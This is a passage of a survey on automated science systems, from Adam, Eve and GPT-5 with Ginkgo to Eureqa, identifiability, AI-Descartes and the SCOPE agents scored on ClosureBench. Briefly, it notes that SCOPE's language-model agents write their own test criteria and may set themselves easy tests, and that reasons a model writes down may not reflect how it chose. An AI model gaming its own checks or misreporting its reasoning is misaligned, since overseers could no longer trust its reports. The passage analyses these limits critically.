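| Benefit for the cost, compared with a human scientist | 100 times | Not yet demonstrated |

The measurement target looks plausible, since 10,000 samples at five seconds each would take about 14 hours. Running 1,000 cycles a day in 1,000 vessels is harder, because each cycle can last only one day on average, and replacing 95% of the old liquid takes 15 hours at the flow rate above. Even if each vessel failed only one day in a thousand, Genesis would have to detect about one failure a day.

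The software has made some progress without the full hardware. One program proposed 2,094 possible improvements to a model of yeast metabolism, but testing them is much harder. In September 2025, Wikswo was still building a prototype with 1,000 bioreactors and trying to reduce the number of tubes, pumps and valves, according to Vanderbilt University's *John Wikswo*.

Of the systems Wikswo went on to build, Genesis is the closest to the Automated Biology Explorer, but its software comes from King's group, and the published accounts of Genesis do not mention Eureqa. The group favours models written in logic because many existing programs can infer new structure in them, which is much harder with differential equations. It is unclear whether Eureqa ever ran a loop with living cells. The yeast was simulated, and Süel supplied the bacterial data. Bongard and Lipson's four-legged robot ran its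 own physical tests, but with a different program and no cells.

### Searching for drugs, patterns and recipes

Eve had a more practical purpose than Adam, which was to find drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) reports that Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day. To look for malaria drugs, the team replaced a gene that yeast needs with the parasite's version in some strains and the human version in another. Each strain produced a different fluorescent colour, so Eve could grow them together and see which ones a compound slowed. A promising drug would slow the yeast with the parasite's gene but not the yeast with the human one.

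Eve first tested part of a chemical library and fitted a formula that predicted a compound's effect from its structure. It then picked compounds whose predicted effects were promising or uncertain, tested them and refitted the formula. In the experimental trial, Eve started from 4,800 compounds and went through three rounds of 96. It could choose only from its library because it had no equipment for making new compounds.

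Eve's best-known result in that paper came from ordinary screening rather than this loop. It tested about 1,600 approved drugs one after another and found that TNP-470, a compound studied as a cancer treatment, slowed the growth of the yeast with a malaria gene. Separate enzyme tests confirmed that TNP-470 was about 1,000 times more potent against the parasite's enzyme than against the human one. Eve later found that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, inhibits the same enzyme. Williams and colleagues also argue that intelligent selection saves money, but they tested this by simulation, using stored results from an earlier screen of all 14,400 compounds in one library in place of new experiments. In the example they show, testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest.

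Naik, Kangas and colleagues (2016), in *Active machine learning-driven experimentation to determine compound effects on protein patterns*, used a loop to learn how drugs change the location of proteins inside mouse cells. They studied 48 proteins under 48 conditions, which were 47 drug treatments, some of them the same compound at different doses, and a control with no drug. They listed every protein and condition twice under different numbers, so the program had 96 of each to choose from, to see whether it would work out which ones were the same.

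Robots added the drugs and photographed the cells. Software converted each image into numbers and sorted similar images into patterns. The program grouped drugs that seemed to have the same effects and proteins that seemed to respond alike. Each round, it chose 96 experiments to test as many of these groupings as possible. Its predictions got worse after the second round, because it had treated coincidences as regularities, and then improved substantially after the third. It continued for 30 rounds, until the budget ran out, and no person chose any of the experiments.

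According to the abstract, the program learned an accurate model from 29% of the possible experiments. That is a share of the 9,216 combinations on the duplicated list. The program had tried 72% of the 2,304 distinct combinations. The published overall accuracy of 92% includes the experiments already done, all counted as correct. For experiments not yet done, the accuracy was about 75%. If the program knew the results for 72% of the combinations and got three-quarters of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be 93%, close to the published figure. Most of the 92% therefore seems to come from experiments it had already run.

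A better test used six proteins that the program had never seen. Given only images of these proteins without drugs, it predicted the drugs' effects correctly 98% of the time. Always predicting no change would have been right 85% of the time. Naik and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that random experiments would have produced an accuracy 40% lower, but they did not run those experiments.

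Naik and colleagues set the rules for rejecting bad images from the first round alone, so new kinds of bad image passed in later rounds. One of the 51 patterns the program identified was probably just a well with too many cells, and another included out-of-focus images. The team had kept people out of quality control in case they rejected subtle effects, but later concluded that monitoring the data would probably have improved the results. People also had to replace the microscope's lamps about every 100 hours to limit changes in brightness.

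The GPT-5 project avoided growth problems by using no living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, DNA directs the production of a protein in a mixture of chemicals and lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 searched for a mixture that made a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. It proposed 78 mixtures per plate, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six months, Smith and colleagues tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. GPT-5's six rounds account for 480 of the plates and 29,527 of the mixtures.

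The best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method, and produced 27% more protein per litre. These figures came from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' plates, the same mixture produced only about a tenth as much protein. Smith and colleagues took the older method's figures from its published paper and did not test the two methods side by side.

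It is hard to tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the older method's cost. Going by the published figures, the cost of a litre of the mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and about five-sixths of this drop came from using less lysate and DNA. The robots dispensed both in constant amounts, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen those amounts. It did find chemicals that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts, but staff helped. Before the fourth round, they introduced a new DNA design and better lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a preprint describing the record it was meant to beat. Performance then jumped, and we can't tell which change was responsible.

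Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions and bought, prepared and loaded the chemicals. They also generated twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the software check, so the low rate of faulty plates reflects both GPT-5 and the check. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced people and covered only one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, they detected nine, six of them in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory stain. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* says that autonomous platforms have succeeded at narrow tasks such as improving enzymes, and that the next step is to engineer whole cells.

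### Which decisions people kept

King rates scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments and updates its model, while people set the objective, the available actions and the limits. Most of the working systems seem to fit level 3, but the diauxic-shift study is closer to level 2 because its cycles were semi-automated. The table shows who made each decision.

| System | Goal | Variables | Building blocks or hypotheses | Experiments | Interpretation |
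|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | People | Program, using a model that people supplied | Program | Program, with checks by people |
| Eve | People | People | Program, using a type of formula that people chose | Program, after an initial screen | Program ranked compounds; people confirmed the best |
| Drug and protein study | People | People | Program | Program | Program sorted the images; people considered their biological meaning |
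| Diauxic-shift study | People | People | Programs, starting from a published model | Programs, plus a random set for comparison | People, with software that ranked the genes |
| Genesis, as planned | People | People | Program | Program | Program |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | People, partly following GPT-5's suggestions | GPT-5 | GPT-5, within limits that people set | GPT-5, with guidance and checks by people |

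People let every system choose individual experiments, the decision ABE was meant to automate. They still chose the goal and what the instruments would measure. Adam's mistake about YIL033C shows how much can depend on the model people supply.

Only GPT-5 helped choose the variables. In its notes on the early rounds, it kept suggesting chemicals that were not on its list. Staff asked it to rank more than 20 of them, bought those that were for sale and made them available in later rounds. Several were in the best mixtures. GPT-5 had suggested some of them before it saw the preprint showing that they had been important to the earlier record. However, chemists already knew these substances, and GPT-5 may have read about their use in similar mixtures during training. It also suggested enzymes, but the robots never tested most of them because staff could not buy them.

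## When an equation predicts correctly and no one can explain it

People still had to interpret the results of most of these systems, and the best-known case in which they could not involved Eureqa. Gürol Süel, then a biologist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, had measured how conditions inside single bacterial cells fluctuated. He sent the data to Lipson and asked what rules lay behind them.

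### Süel's bacteria

Vanderbilt University's 2011 article has the fullest account of the search. Lipson and Schmidt first gave Eureqa the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine, but Süel told them that the resulting equations made no sense. They decided that sine and cosine were irrelevant and that the program needed time delays, which let an equation use a variable's earlier value, such as the amount of a protein 20 minutes ago. A cell takes time to make a protein, so switching on a gene has a delayed effect. With time delays, Eureqa found equations simpler than the ones Süel had derived himself, but he did not know how to interpret them.

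In Communications of the ACM's *Deep Data Dives Discover Natural Laws* (2009), Lipson said that neither his group nor Süel had any idea what the results meant. In Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), Süel recalled thinking that he understood the two equations, then doubting it. He believed that he and Lipson were close, and he expected that simple principles would eventually describe even the most complicated processes. Lipson said that they couldn't publish an equation without explaining it. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines* (undated, about 2011 or 2012), he said that they had been struggling for three years and that he might just have discovered the answer, which the article doesn't include.

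The accounts differ on what the data were and what Eureqa found:

| Account | Data | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications of the ACM, 2009 | "Metabolic data" | Two invariants that predicted new data | None |
| Radiolab, 2010 | Single-cell measurements | Two equations that matched new data | Süel thought it was close |
| Vanderbilt University, 2011 | Single-cell measurements | A set of equations, simpler than Süel's | None |
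| Cornell Alumni Magazine, about 2011–12 | Dynamics of a bacterium | A series of equations | Lipson thought he might have it |
| Science News, 2012 | Genetics of cell division and growth | One equation, simpler than Süel's | Scientists were still looking |

These accounts can't all be exact, since an invariant is different from an equation for how fast a quantity changes. The journalists may have simplified, or Lipson may have been describing different runs of the program.

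No later paper seems to contain the equations or an explanation of them. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Schmidt names the yeast study as his most important application and doesn't mention Süel's bacteria. The claim that the equations predicted new data rests on what Lipson told two journalists and on a Radiolab presenter's summary. None of these accounts gives an equation, the size of the error or the number of cells, or describes how the new data differed from the old. The last omission is serious because even linear equations had predicted the simulated yeast well near its normal rhythm. A successful prediction for similar cells would therefore not have shown that Eureqa's equations were right.

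Lipson called the case a preview of what is to come in science. He may have had a true law that nobody could understand, a wrong equation that happened to fit, or familiar biology in an unfamiliar arrangement. He and Süel held the equations back until they could explain them, which also kept the equations from others who might have explained them.

### Short equations that are hard to read

Publication might not have been enough, because an equation can be short and accurate without its terms standing for anything. *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints* (2023) points out that the search may return any equation that fits the data, and that restricting it to physically meaningful equations could make a suitable one very hard to find.

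Time delays are a good example of how few symbols it takes. Suppose that the protein that blocks its own gene affects production only after a delay of τ hours. Production now depends on how much protein there was τ hours ago:

dx/dt = 10 / (1 + x(t − τ)²) − x

The protein level settles at x = 2 if there is no delay or a delay of one hour. If the delay is two hours, the level keeps rising and falling about every five and a half hours. The behaviour changes at a delay of about 1.8 hours, a number that appears nowhere in the equation. Such systems are mathematically difficult because their state has infinitely many dimensions, as *Data-driven Discovery of Delay Differential Equations* (2024) describes. Although x is the only variable, a computer needs every value of x over the past τ hours to calculate what happens next.

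Biologists can make sense of short delay equations when they know what the variables stand for. *Small delay, big waves* (2011) uses two equations, one with a delay, to model how single *E. coli* cells respond to DNA damage. The researchers built the model from what they knew of the biology, so they knew what each variable meant before they wrote the equations. *SINDy for delay-differential equations* (2022) reports an equation that a program learned from gene activity in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. More zinc seemed to change mainly the delay, not the strength of the interactions. A biologist could therefore look for a step whose timing depends on zinc, although one delay may cover several steps, such as copying the gene, building the protein and folding it.

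A term can also conceal a variable. In 2006 Süel and three colleagues published a model, built by hand, of a switch in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. When food runs short, a few cells start taking up DNA from their surroundings. None of the accounts connects Eureqa's data with this switch, but the model shows the difficulty well. With K and S for the amounts of two proteins, ComK and ComS, one of its two equations is

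dK/dt = a₁ + a₂K²/(a₃ + K²) − K/(1 + K + S)

The constant a₁ is a low background rate of ComK production. The next term represents ComK switching on its own gene, and the last represents the breakdown of ComK. Zhu and colleagues explain that a third protein, MecA, which is not measured in the model, breaks ComK down. ComS competes with ComK for MecA, so ComK lasts longer when there is more ComS. A scientist who got this equation from a program and had never heard of MecA could see that ComS protects ComK, but she might spend years looking for direct contact between the two.

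She might also get the equation in a different arrangement. Since K²/(a₃ + K²) equals 1 − a₃/(a₃ + K²), the production terms can equally be written as

(a₁ + a₂) − a₂a₃/(a₃ + K²)

The original version suggests that a protein switches its gene on, while this one suggests that the gene is fully on by default and ComK relieves a blockage. Both are the same equation, so no measurement of K and S can show which mechanism is right. In *Distilling identifiable and interpretable dynamic models from biological data*, Massonis, Villaverde and Banga ran the sparse regression program SINDy-PI on simulated data from Süel's model, and it returned the second version.

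Rearranging one term can change the apparent meaning of others. Another of their models describes bacteria, B, under attack by immune cells, I. With constants chosen for illustration, the original equation and the arrangement that SINDy-PI returned are

dB/dt = 2B − 0.5B² − 0.3BI − 0.1·BI²/(B + I)

dB/dt = 2B − 0.4B² − 0.4BI − 0.1·B³/(B + I)

Both versions give the same rate for every B and I, such as 0.77 when B = 1 and I = 2. In the first, 0.5 measures crowding among the bacteria, 0.3 is the rate at which immune cells kill them, and the last term is the effect of chemical signals that the bacteria release. A reader of the second version would get the crowding and the killing wrong, and would think the last term is a loss that shrinks as immune cells increase, when in the original it grows.

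Mathematically distinct equations can fit noisy data equally well. Biologists often describe a growing population of microbes with one of two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz. Growth per cell slows by the same amount with each additional cell in the logistic, and with each doubling of the population in the Gompertz. The two curves suggest different limits on growth, but noisy counts may not distinguish them. Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, used data to learn growth equations that predict better than either curve, but better prediction alone doesn't reveal what limits the bacteria's growth.

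Sometimes an odd result does lead to an explanation. *Discovering data‐driven microbial growth models with symbolic regression* covers 14 species of microbe. Symbolic regression by itself did not favour biologically interpretable models, but the cumulative gain in population was more informative than the current population. The researchers related this to food, which a growth curve doesn't record. If each cell eats at a constant rate, the total eaten so far is proportional to the area under the growth curve, so the cumulative gain served as a proxy for food consumption.

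Finally, there may be too many equations, even if each is clear. A biochemist can read any of the seven yeast equations, but no single one shows the oscillation, because it comes from how they interact. According to Vanderbilt University, Wikswo cites research suggesting that people can process only seven pieces of data at a time. If modeling a mammalian cell takes 100,000 equations, reading them at one a minute would take about ten months of full-time work. The reader would then have to consider how they interact, and there are about five billion pairs.

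### Constants that no measurement can separate

In the rearranged equations, the data determined the behaviour completely and only the reading was in doubt. With other models, the data can't even determine the constants. Suppose that a cell copies a gene into k₁ messages per hour and makes k₂ protein molecules from each message. If the protein breaks down at rate d, its amount x follows

dx/dt = k₁k₂ − d·x

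The two constants appear only as a product. With d = 1, a cell that makes 2 messages an hour and 50 proteins from each has the same curve as one that makes 20 messages an hour and 5 proteins from each. Both make 100 proteins an hour and settle at x = 100. Measuring x more precisely or starting from a different level can't distinguish the two cells.

The difference matters as soon as someone changes the cell. Suppose a biologist inserts an extra copy of the gene that adds 2 messages an hour. In the first cell, production doubles to 200. In the second, it rises only to 110. The equation predicted the normal cell perfectly but gave her no way to tell which would happen. Counting the messages would show which kind of cell she had, but only if someone thought to measure them.

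This is a failure of structural identifiability, which depends on the equations and the variables measured. Practical identifiability also depends on the amount and quality of the data. Sir Isaac's yeast model had a practical identifiability problem, because the data determined only about 35 of its 65 constants, and more data might have helped.

Massonis and colleagues built a check for structural identifiability into automatic model discovery, and believe they were the first to do so. Their program calculates how the measured quantity, its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on would respond to a small change in each unknown. The example has four unknowns, which are k₁, k₂, d and the starting amount of protein. Doubling k₁ and halving k₂ leaves the measured quantity and all of these rates unchanged, so the data can determine only three independent numbers. When the program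 finds constants that can offset each other in this way, it rewrites the model with fewer constants.

It then tries to make the model readable. It breaks complicated fractions into simpler pieces and compares them with a dictionary of terms biochemists already use, such as the Michaelis–Menten law. A human expert can also do the matching.

Massonis and colleagues tried this on six simulated systems, including the yeast model. Many of the faults they found were trivial. The fraction 3x/(2 + 4x) equals 6x/(4 + 8x), so a program that fits all three numbers separately can't find unique values for them. Dividing through by one of them fixes this. For this reason, only one of the 16 constants in SINDy-PI's version of Süel's model was identifiable. Dividing through left 12 constants, all identifiable, but the equation didn't show ComK switching on its own gene until it was rewritten again.

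Their model of the colon lining has a more serious fault. Stem cells in the model renew themselves at one rate and die at another, but only the difference between the rates affects the measurements. Renewal of 0.5 a day with death of 0.1 gives the same measurements as renewal of 0.9 with death of 0.5. If a drug stopped renewal, though, cells would be lost five times as fast in the second case. The program replaces the two rates with a single constant for their difference, which the data can determine uniquely. This makes the estimate more reliable, but the constant combines two processes, so the biologist learns nothing more about either one.

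The program recovered an identifiable, readable model in all six cases. However, the data came from known models and included every variable, so Massonis and colleagues knew what a correct answer should look like. The dictionary also limits the method to mechanisms that biologists have already described. If Eureqa's equations for Süel's bacteria reflected a new mechanism, nothing in the dictionary would have matched it.

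### Why the machine ran that experiment

Süel at least knew where his data came from, but the operator of a closed loop may not know why the program ran the experiments it did. Krešimir Josić, a mathematician at the University of Houston, stressed how much people contributed to Eureqa's results by choosing the problem, steering and tuning the search, and deciding which results were interesting. The loop that Lipson and Wikswo were building would have left less of this work to people.

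Cornell Alumni Magazine describes how Eureqa, running at Cornell, controlled experiments at Vanderbilt over the internet. The article names yeast growth among the topics but gives no results. Lipson said the program produces three models at the end, and a human scientist has to decide whether they make sense. By then the program has discarded most of its candidates, and the scientist can't tell from the remaining three what it rejected.

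Suppose such a program doubles the salt in a culture and halves the glucose because the predictions of two of its 20 candidate equations differ most for that mixture. In one of these equations, salt slows glucose uptake. The result counts against that equation, so the program deletes it. Three months later, the operator can look up the mixture and the result, but unless the program saved its candidates, she can't tell why it ran the experiment. If a colleague asks whether salt might act through glucose uptake, she won't know that the program has already tested the idea.

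She can write the colleague's idea as an equation and compare it with the stored data. This may not show which equation is right, because the program chose those data to separate other equations. In the earlier example with two curves, the losing equation fit the data to within the noise once it was refitted. Even after a hundred measurements, a new equation can remain untested against the winner if their predictions differ only under conditions that no earlier disagreement led the program to try.

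The records show which conditions the program never tried. If every culture was kept at 37 degrees, readers can see that the run contains no evidence about the effect of temperature. Explanations the program never considered, such as the kinase in Adam's case, are much harder to identify because the records don't include them.

The choice of a particular experiment may have no scientific reason. Genetic programming is partly random, so a second run on the same data can produce different candidate equations and therefore different experiments. If the experiment was chosen by formula, anyone with the saved candidates can recalculate the score. SciExplorer uses no score, and the reasons its language model writes down may not reflect how it chose.

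### Opaque equations and opaque networks

A neural network is also an equation, but a long one. Even a small network with one input, ten internal units and one output has 31 constants, and none of them has a meaning of its own. Because networks are opaque, researchers sometimes use symbolic regression to turn them into formulas. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression for Missing Physics* (2026) describes how engineers put a network inside a differential equation to stand for the part they don't know, train it on data and then search for a formula that reproduces its output. It also warns that the usual genetic search gives a single answer with no measure of confidence, so a neat formula can look more certain than it is.

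Even when nobody can explain it, a short equation allows checks that are difficult or impossible with a network. Suppose a program found 10x/(2 + x) in data on a chemical that none of the scientists understood. They could still see that it gives zero when x is zero and approaches 10 as x grows. A network fitted to the same points may also level off, but many networks do so because of the functions they are built from, whatever the data. The scientists could also work out that if x is a concentration, the 2 must have the same units, and that it is the concentration at which the response reaches half its maximum. They could then ask whether such a concentration ever occurs in a cell.

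Signs are just as useful, since one was enough to expose the misprint in the published ATP equation. A reader would have no such clue to an error in one of a network's 31 constants. A researcher can also delete a term from an equation, calculate what would happen without it, and look for a mutant that behaves that way.

Units can suggest what a term means. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes a machine-found equation for cell division whose key term multiplies the size of a cell by how hard its surroundings squeeze it. The product has units of energy, and a second analysis supported the result. Süel's equations may have offered similar clues, but nobody outside the collaboration can check.

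These checks depend on knowing what the variables are. In later work, Lipson tried to find the variables themselves by analysing videos of moving objects, including double pendulums, lava lamps and fires, according to Columbia Engineering. If a program invented the variables, its equation could be as short as 10x/(2 + x), but a scientist who didn't know what x was could not assign a unit to the 2 or judge whether a sign was plausible.

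## Methods for getting explanations from machine findings

Lipson told Vanderbilt University in 2011 that "we may have to create another program" to interpret equations that nobody could understand. Several groups have since built programs that do part of this work, and the programs offer different kinds of explanation.

The simplest method is to build existing scientific knowledge into the search for an equation, so that the search discards candidates that conflict with it. The kinds of knowledge Bartlett and colleagues list are units, symmetries, conservation laws, known behaviour at extreme values, and theories in which only one term is missing.

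In the earlier example with four measurements, this can rule out two equations without another measurement. Suppose that y is the speed of a reaction and x is the concentration of its reactant. With no reactant there is no reaction, so y must be zero when x is zero. But the straight line 3.43 + 0.62x gives a speed of 3.43 at x = 0, and 8.13 − 5.08/x gives negative speeds below x = 0.62. Checking units rules out less, because a fitted constant can have whatever units the equation needs. The straight line passes that check if 3.43 is a speed.

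However, 10x/(2 + x) and 6.67(1 − 2^−x) both start at zero, rise and level off, so neither is ruled out. The scientist learns that neither equation is absurd, but not why either should hold. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that language models could put equations into ordinary words, an idea close to Lipson's.

### Deriving an equation from theory

AI-Descartes tests whether an equation follows from existing theory. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*. It takes in data and axioms, which are background laws written in logic. Symbolic regression proposes formulas, and a theorem prover tries to derive them from the axioms. If the prover fails, the system measures how consistent the formula is with the theory, which *ERBench* (2026) calls a distance to derivability, and can weigh this distance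 against the fit to the data.

In one test in the preprint *AI Descartes* (2021), an electric charge q moves at speed v around a circle of radius r and acts as a small magnet of strength qvr/2. The symbolic regression search returned 0.5022qvr. The theorem prover could not derive this formula because the theory gives exactly one half, but it could show that the theory implies some constant times qvr. Across five problems, the prover derived one formula as the search returned it and the other four with the constants unspecified.

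A derivation can supply real understanding. In textbook physics, a charge q moving at speed v around a circle of radius r acts as a magnet, whose strength is the current multiplied by the area of the loop. The charge passes any point on the circle v/(2πr) times a second, so the current is qv/(2πr). The area is πr², so the strength is qvr/2. Someone who follows these steps knows where the half comes from and can predict that squashing the circle into a thin loop of the same length would weaken the magnet, because the area would shrink.

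The method depends on having the right axioms, and so does its successor AI-Hilbert, which searches the data and the theory together, as the title *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* indicates. Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, deal with theories that are incomplete. Their program takes a set of axioms and a formula that the axioms can't explain, and returns axioms that would fill the gap. Suppose the theory includes x² = ay², where nobody has measured y, and the data give b²x² = az². Multiplying the first equation by b² and comparing it with the second gives

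a(z² − b²y²) = 0

So z = by, z = −by or a = 0, and adding any one of these to the theory explains the formula. The scientist can't tell from the algebra which is true. If a is the mass of a pendulum, a = 0 is absurd, but if a is a temperature in Celsius, it may make sense. If the scientist also gives up the first axiom, six different pairs of axioms each imply the formula.

She therefore gets a list of possible reasons and has to choose between them on other grounds. The list is also limited to polynomial equations, which excludes 6.67(1 − 2^−x), and to variables already in the theory. A program like this might connect a formula to a known but unmeasured protein, but it would not propose a protein that no biologist had described.

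Biologists seldom have axioms, but yeast metabolism is a partial exception. Tiukova and colleagues describe LGEM+, a program that turns a model of yeast metabolism into logical rules. Under one rule, a reaction is active if its two starting substances and at least one enzyme that can drive it are present in the cell. A theorem prover uses these rules to work out whether a strain will grow, so a biologist can trace a prediction of growth back through the reactions. The rules are readable, but they predict only whether the yeast grows, not how fast.

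### Attaching a mechanism to an equation

SCOPE starts from a guess about the mechanism, so it doesn't need a complete theory. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Equation Search*, built it from three agents, which are language models that can use software tools. The agents receive data, descriptions of the variables and access to the scientific literature. Each writes a conjecture with six parts. Hu and colleagues illustrate them with an enzyme reaction of speed y and reactant concentration x:

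- Mechanism: the enzyme has a limited number of active sites, the places where the reactant binds and reacts.
- Variables: x and y.
- Relationship: y rises with x and levels off.
- Prediction: doubling x raises y by a smaller percentage when x is already high.
- Equations: ax/(b + x) or a(1 − e^(−bx)).
- Evidence: the gains shrink as x rises, but nobody has observed a plateau or measured how many sites are occupied.

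In each round, an agent runs PySR or LLM-SR from its own list of equations, chooses an open question and proposes an experiment. It must state beforehand which result it expects and which would count against the conjecture. Ordinary code then compares the outcome with these criteria and marks each prediction as supported, refuted or inconclusive. The agent's instructions forbid it to overrule the verdict, so it can't easily recast a failure as a success. But because the agent writes the criteria, it may set itself an easy test.

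Every two rounds, the agents share their evidence and vote for the most convincing line of research. They stop when the vote is unanimous or after ten rounds. A language model then writes a report with the best equation, the evidence for its interpretation and the open questions. An operator who wants to know why the program changed the salt and glucose together could look up the question the experiment was meant to answer. LLM-AutoSciLab instead organises its work around rival equations.

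### Limited active sites, or just a curve that levels off

The two equations in the enzyme conjecture have the same forms as 10x/(2 + x) and 6.67(1 − 2^−x). A measurement at x = 10 can distinguish those two curves, but the conjecture allows both forms, so either result would be consistent with it.

Testing the stated prediction doesn't help much either. If the speed is 10x/(2 + x), doubling x from 1 to 2 raises it by 50%, and doubling x from 16 to 32 raises it by only 6%. Measuring these increases would confirm that the curve levels off, but in a living cell the same curve could arise because the membrane lets the reactant in at a limited rate, while most of the enzyme inside is idle.

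Hu and colleagues don't name an experiment that would settle the matter, but standard biochemistry offers several. The table gives the expected results under each explanation:

| Experiment | Active sites are the limit | Entry into the cell is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x from 50 to 100 | Speed rises from 9.6 to 9.8 | Speed rises from 9.6 to 9.8 |
| Double the enzyme at x = 50 | Speed rises from 9.6 to 19.2 | Speed stays near 9.6 |
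| At x = 2, add a molecule that competes for the site, enough to double b | Speed falls from 5 to 3.3 | Speed hardly changes |
| Count the occupied sites at x = 50 | About 96% | Most are empty |

The first experiment shows only that the curve levels off, no matter how precise the measurements are. Doubling the enzyme is much more informative because it changes the supposed cause. It can rule out a limit outside the enzyme, but it doesn't show that the sites are full. Counting the occupied sites is the most direct test, and if the count rises in step with the speed, the explanation is well supported.

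The program can run these tests only if someone has equipped it to vary the amount of enzyme, add a competing molecule or count active sites. If it can vary only x, its experiments support at most the claim that the curve levels off, even if its report mentions active sites.

### How ClosureBench scores an investigation

Hu and colleagues tested SCOPE on ClosureBench, a set of 60 simulated problems from five areas of science and engineering. Each problem hides one relationship inside a system of otherwise known physical equations. In one, a chemical flows through a channel with a heated wall and reacts on the way. The hidden law for the reaction is

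S = −0.025 · C/(C + 0.5) · e^((T − 300)/20)

where C is the concentration and T the temperature in kelvin. The program can set the wall temperature and the concentrations at the inlet and at the start, but not the conditions at each point in the channel. The factor C/(C + 0.5) levels off just as the enzyme curve does, but the simulation contains no active sites. If an agent blamed the levelling off on active sites, no experiment in this simulation could show whether it was right.

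All methods started with 1,000 observations. SCOPE and two simpler agents, ReAct and Reflexion-Exp, could run up to 30 simulations of their choice to get up to 3,000 more. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and Reflexion-Exp also writes itself notes on what has failed. Methods that couldn't choose experiments received 3,000 observations from randomly chosen conditions.

ClosureBench adds three scores to the usual tests of accuracy:

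- Evidence faithfulness = supported statements / all checkable statements in the report.
- Mechanism insight = 2W / (claims in the report + facts on a reference list). W is the total credit for matching claims to facts, with 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one.
- Experimental effectiveness = the gain, from the first equation to the last, in the percentage of test points predicted to within 1%. It averages the gains inside and outside the range of conditions open to the program.

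In the results with the language model Kimi K2.6, a problem counts as solved if at least 95% of the predictions are within 1% of the true value.

| | ReAct | Reflexion-Exp | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, within the range | 28.3% | 32.8% | 39.4% |
| Solved, outside the range | 23.3% | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Evidence faithfulness | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mechanism insight | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Experimental effectiveness | 16.4 points | 15.8 points | 18.9 points |

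PySR, which used random data, solved 14.4% of the problems within the range and 12.2% outside it. SCOPE also beat the two simpler agents on all these measures with two other language models. This seems to be partly because SCOPE keeps considering rival explanations. When Hu and colleagues made all three agents follow one conjecture, with the same budget, the share of problems solved within the range fell from 41.7% to 33.9% with Qwen3.6.

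The scores for the reports are less impressive. With Kimi K2.6, SCOPE's own evidence did not fully support about a third of the checkable statements in its reports. Experimental effectiveness is also hard to interpret, because a program could improve its equation just by searching longer on the original data.

Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each report's evidence faithfulness and mechanism insight without knowing which method had produced it. To check the model's judgements, two of the paper's authors, who had helped design the test, labelled 200 statements for evidence and 150 pairs of claims and facts. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of the statements and 92.7% of the pairs, and the model agreed with their final labels on 92% and 88%.

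A good score doesn't show that any human understands the result, because nobody tested a reader. A report full of safe, obvious statements could score well on evidence faithfulness. Scoring mechanism insight requires a list of correct facts, so nobody could have done it for Süel's bacteria. Those facts cover which variables matter, how they interact and what happens at extremes, so they describe the form of the law more than its cause. A direct test would be to give some scientists the report and others only the equation, then ask both groups to predict the effect of a change neither had seen.

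### Accurate equations with wrong explanations

Hu and colleagues print three complete reports on one ClosureBench problem, and two of them contain fluently worded mistakes. The problem concerns a molten polymer that crystallises as it flows through a cooled channel. The crystallisation rate depends on the temperature, on how much of the polymer has already crystallised, and on shear, which is how strongly neighbouring layers slide past each other. These effects multiply in the hidden law, so a given increase in shear raises the rate by the same percentage at every temperature.

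Reflexion-Exp found an equation whose squared error was only about 0.05% of the variation in the data, but its report wrongly claimed that strong shear flattens the response to temperature. As evidence, it cited the change in the correlation between temperature and rate from low to high shear, which was 0.64 in the data and 0.63 in the equation. The mistake probably arose because polymer near the channel wall is both cooler and under more shear, which makes the two effects easy to confuse. SCOPE pointed out this problem in its report. ReAct made a similar mistake when it concluded that shear and crystallinity were inseparable because their terms shared a pair of brackets in its equation.

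A new intervention can expose an error like this. Suppose that, at the same shear, the rate is 2 at one temperature and 4 at another. If more shear raises the rates to 3 and 6, both have risen by half, so shear has not changed the response to temperature. If the rates rise to 3 and 5, the ratio between them has changed, which gives Reflexion-Exp's explanation some support. The experimenter has to change the wall temperature and the flow separately, because data from a single setting mix their effects.

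Readers can check how an equation behaves in limiting cases without collecting new data. SCOPE's equation for the polymer is far more accurate than Reflexion-Exp's, but it gives a slightly negative crystallization rate when there are no crystals to melt. The equation may still be useful within the range of its data, which doesn't include this case, but a reader who ran the check would know not to treat every term as a real process.

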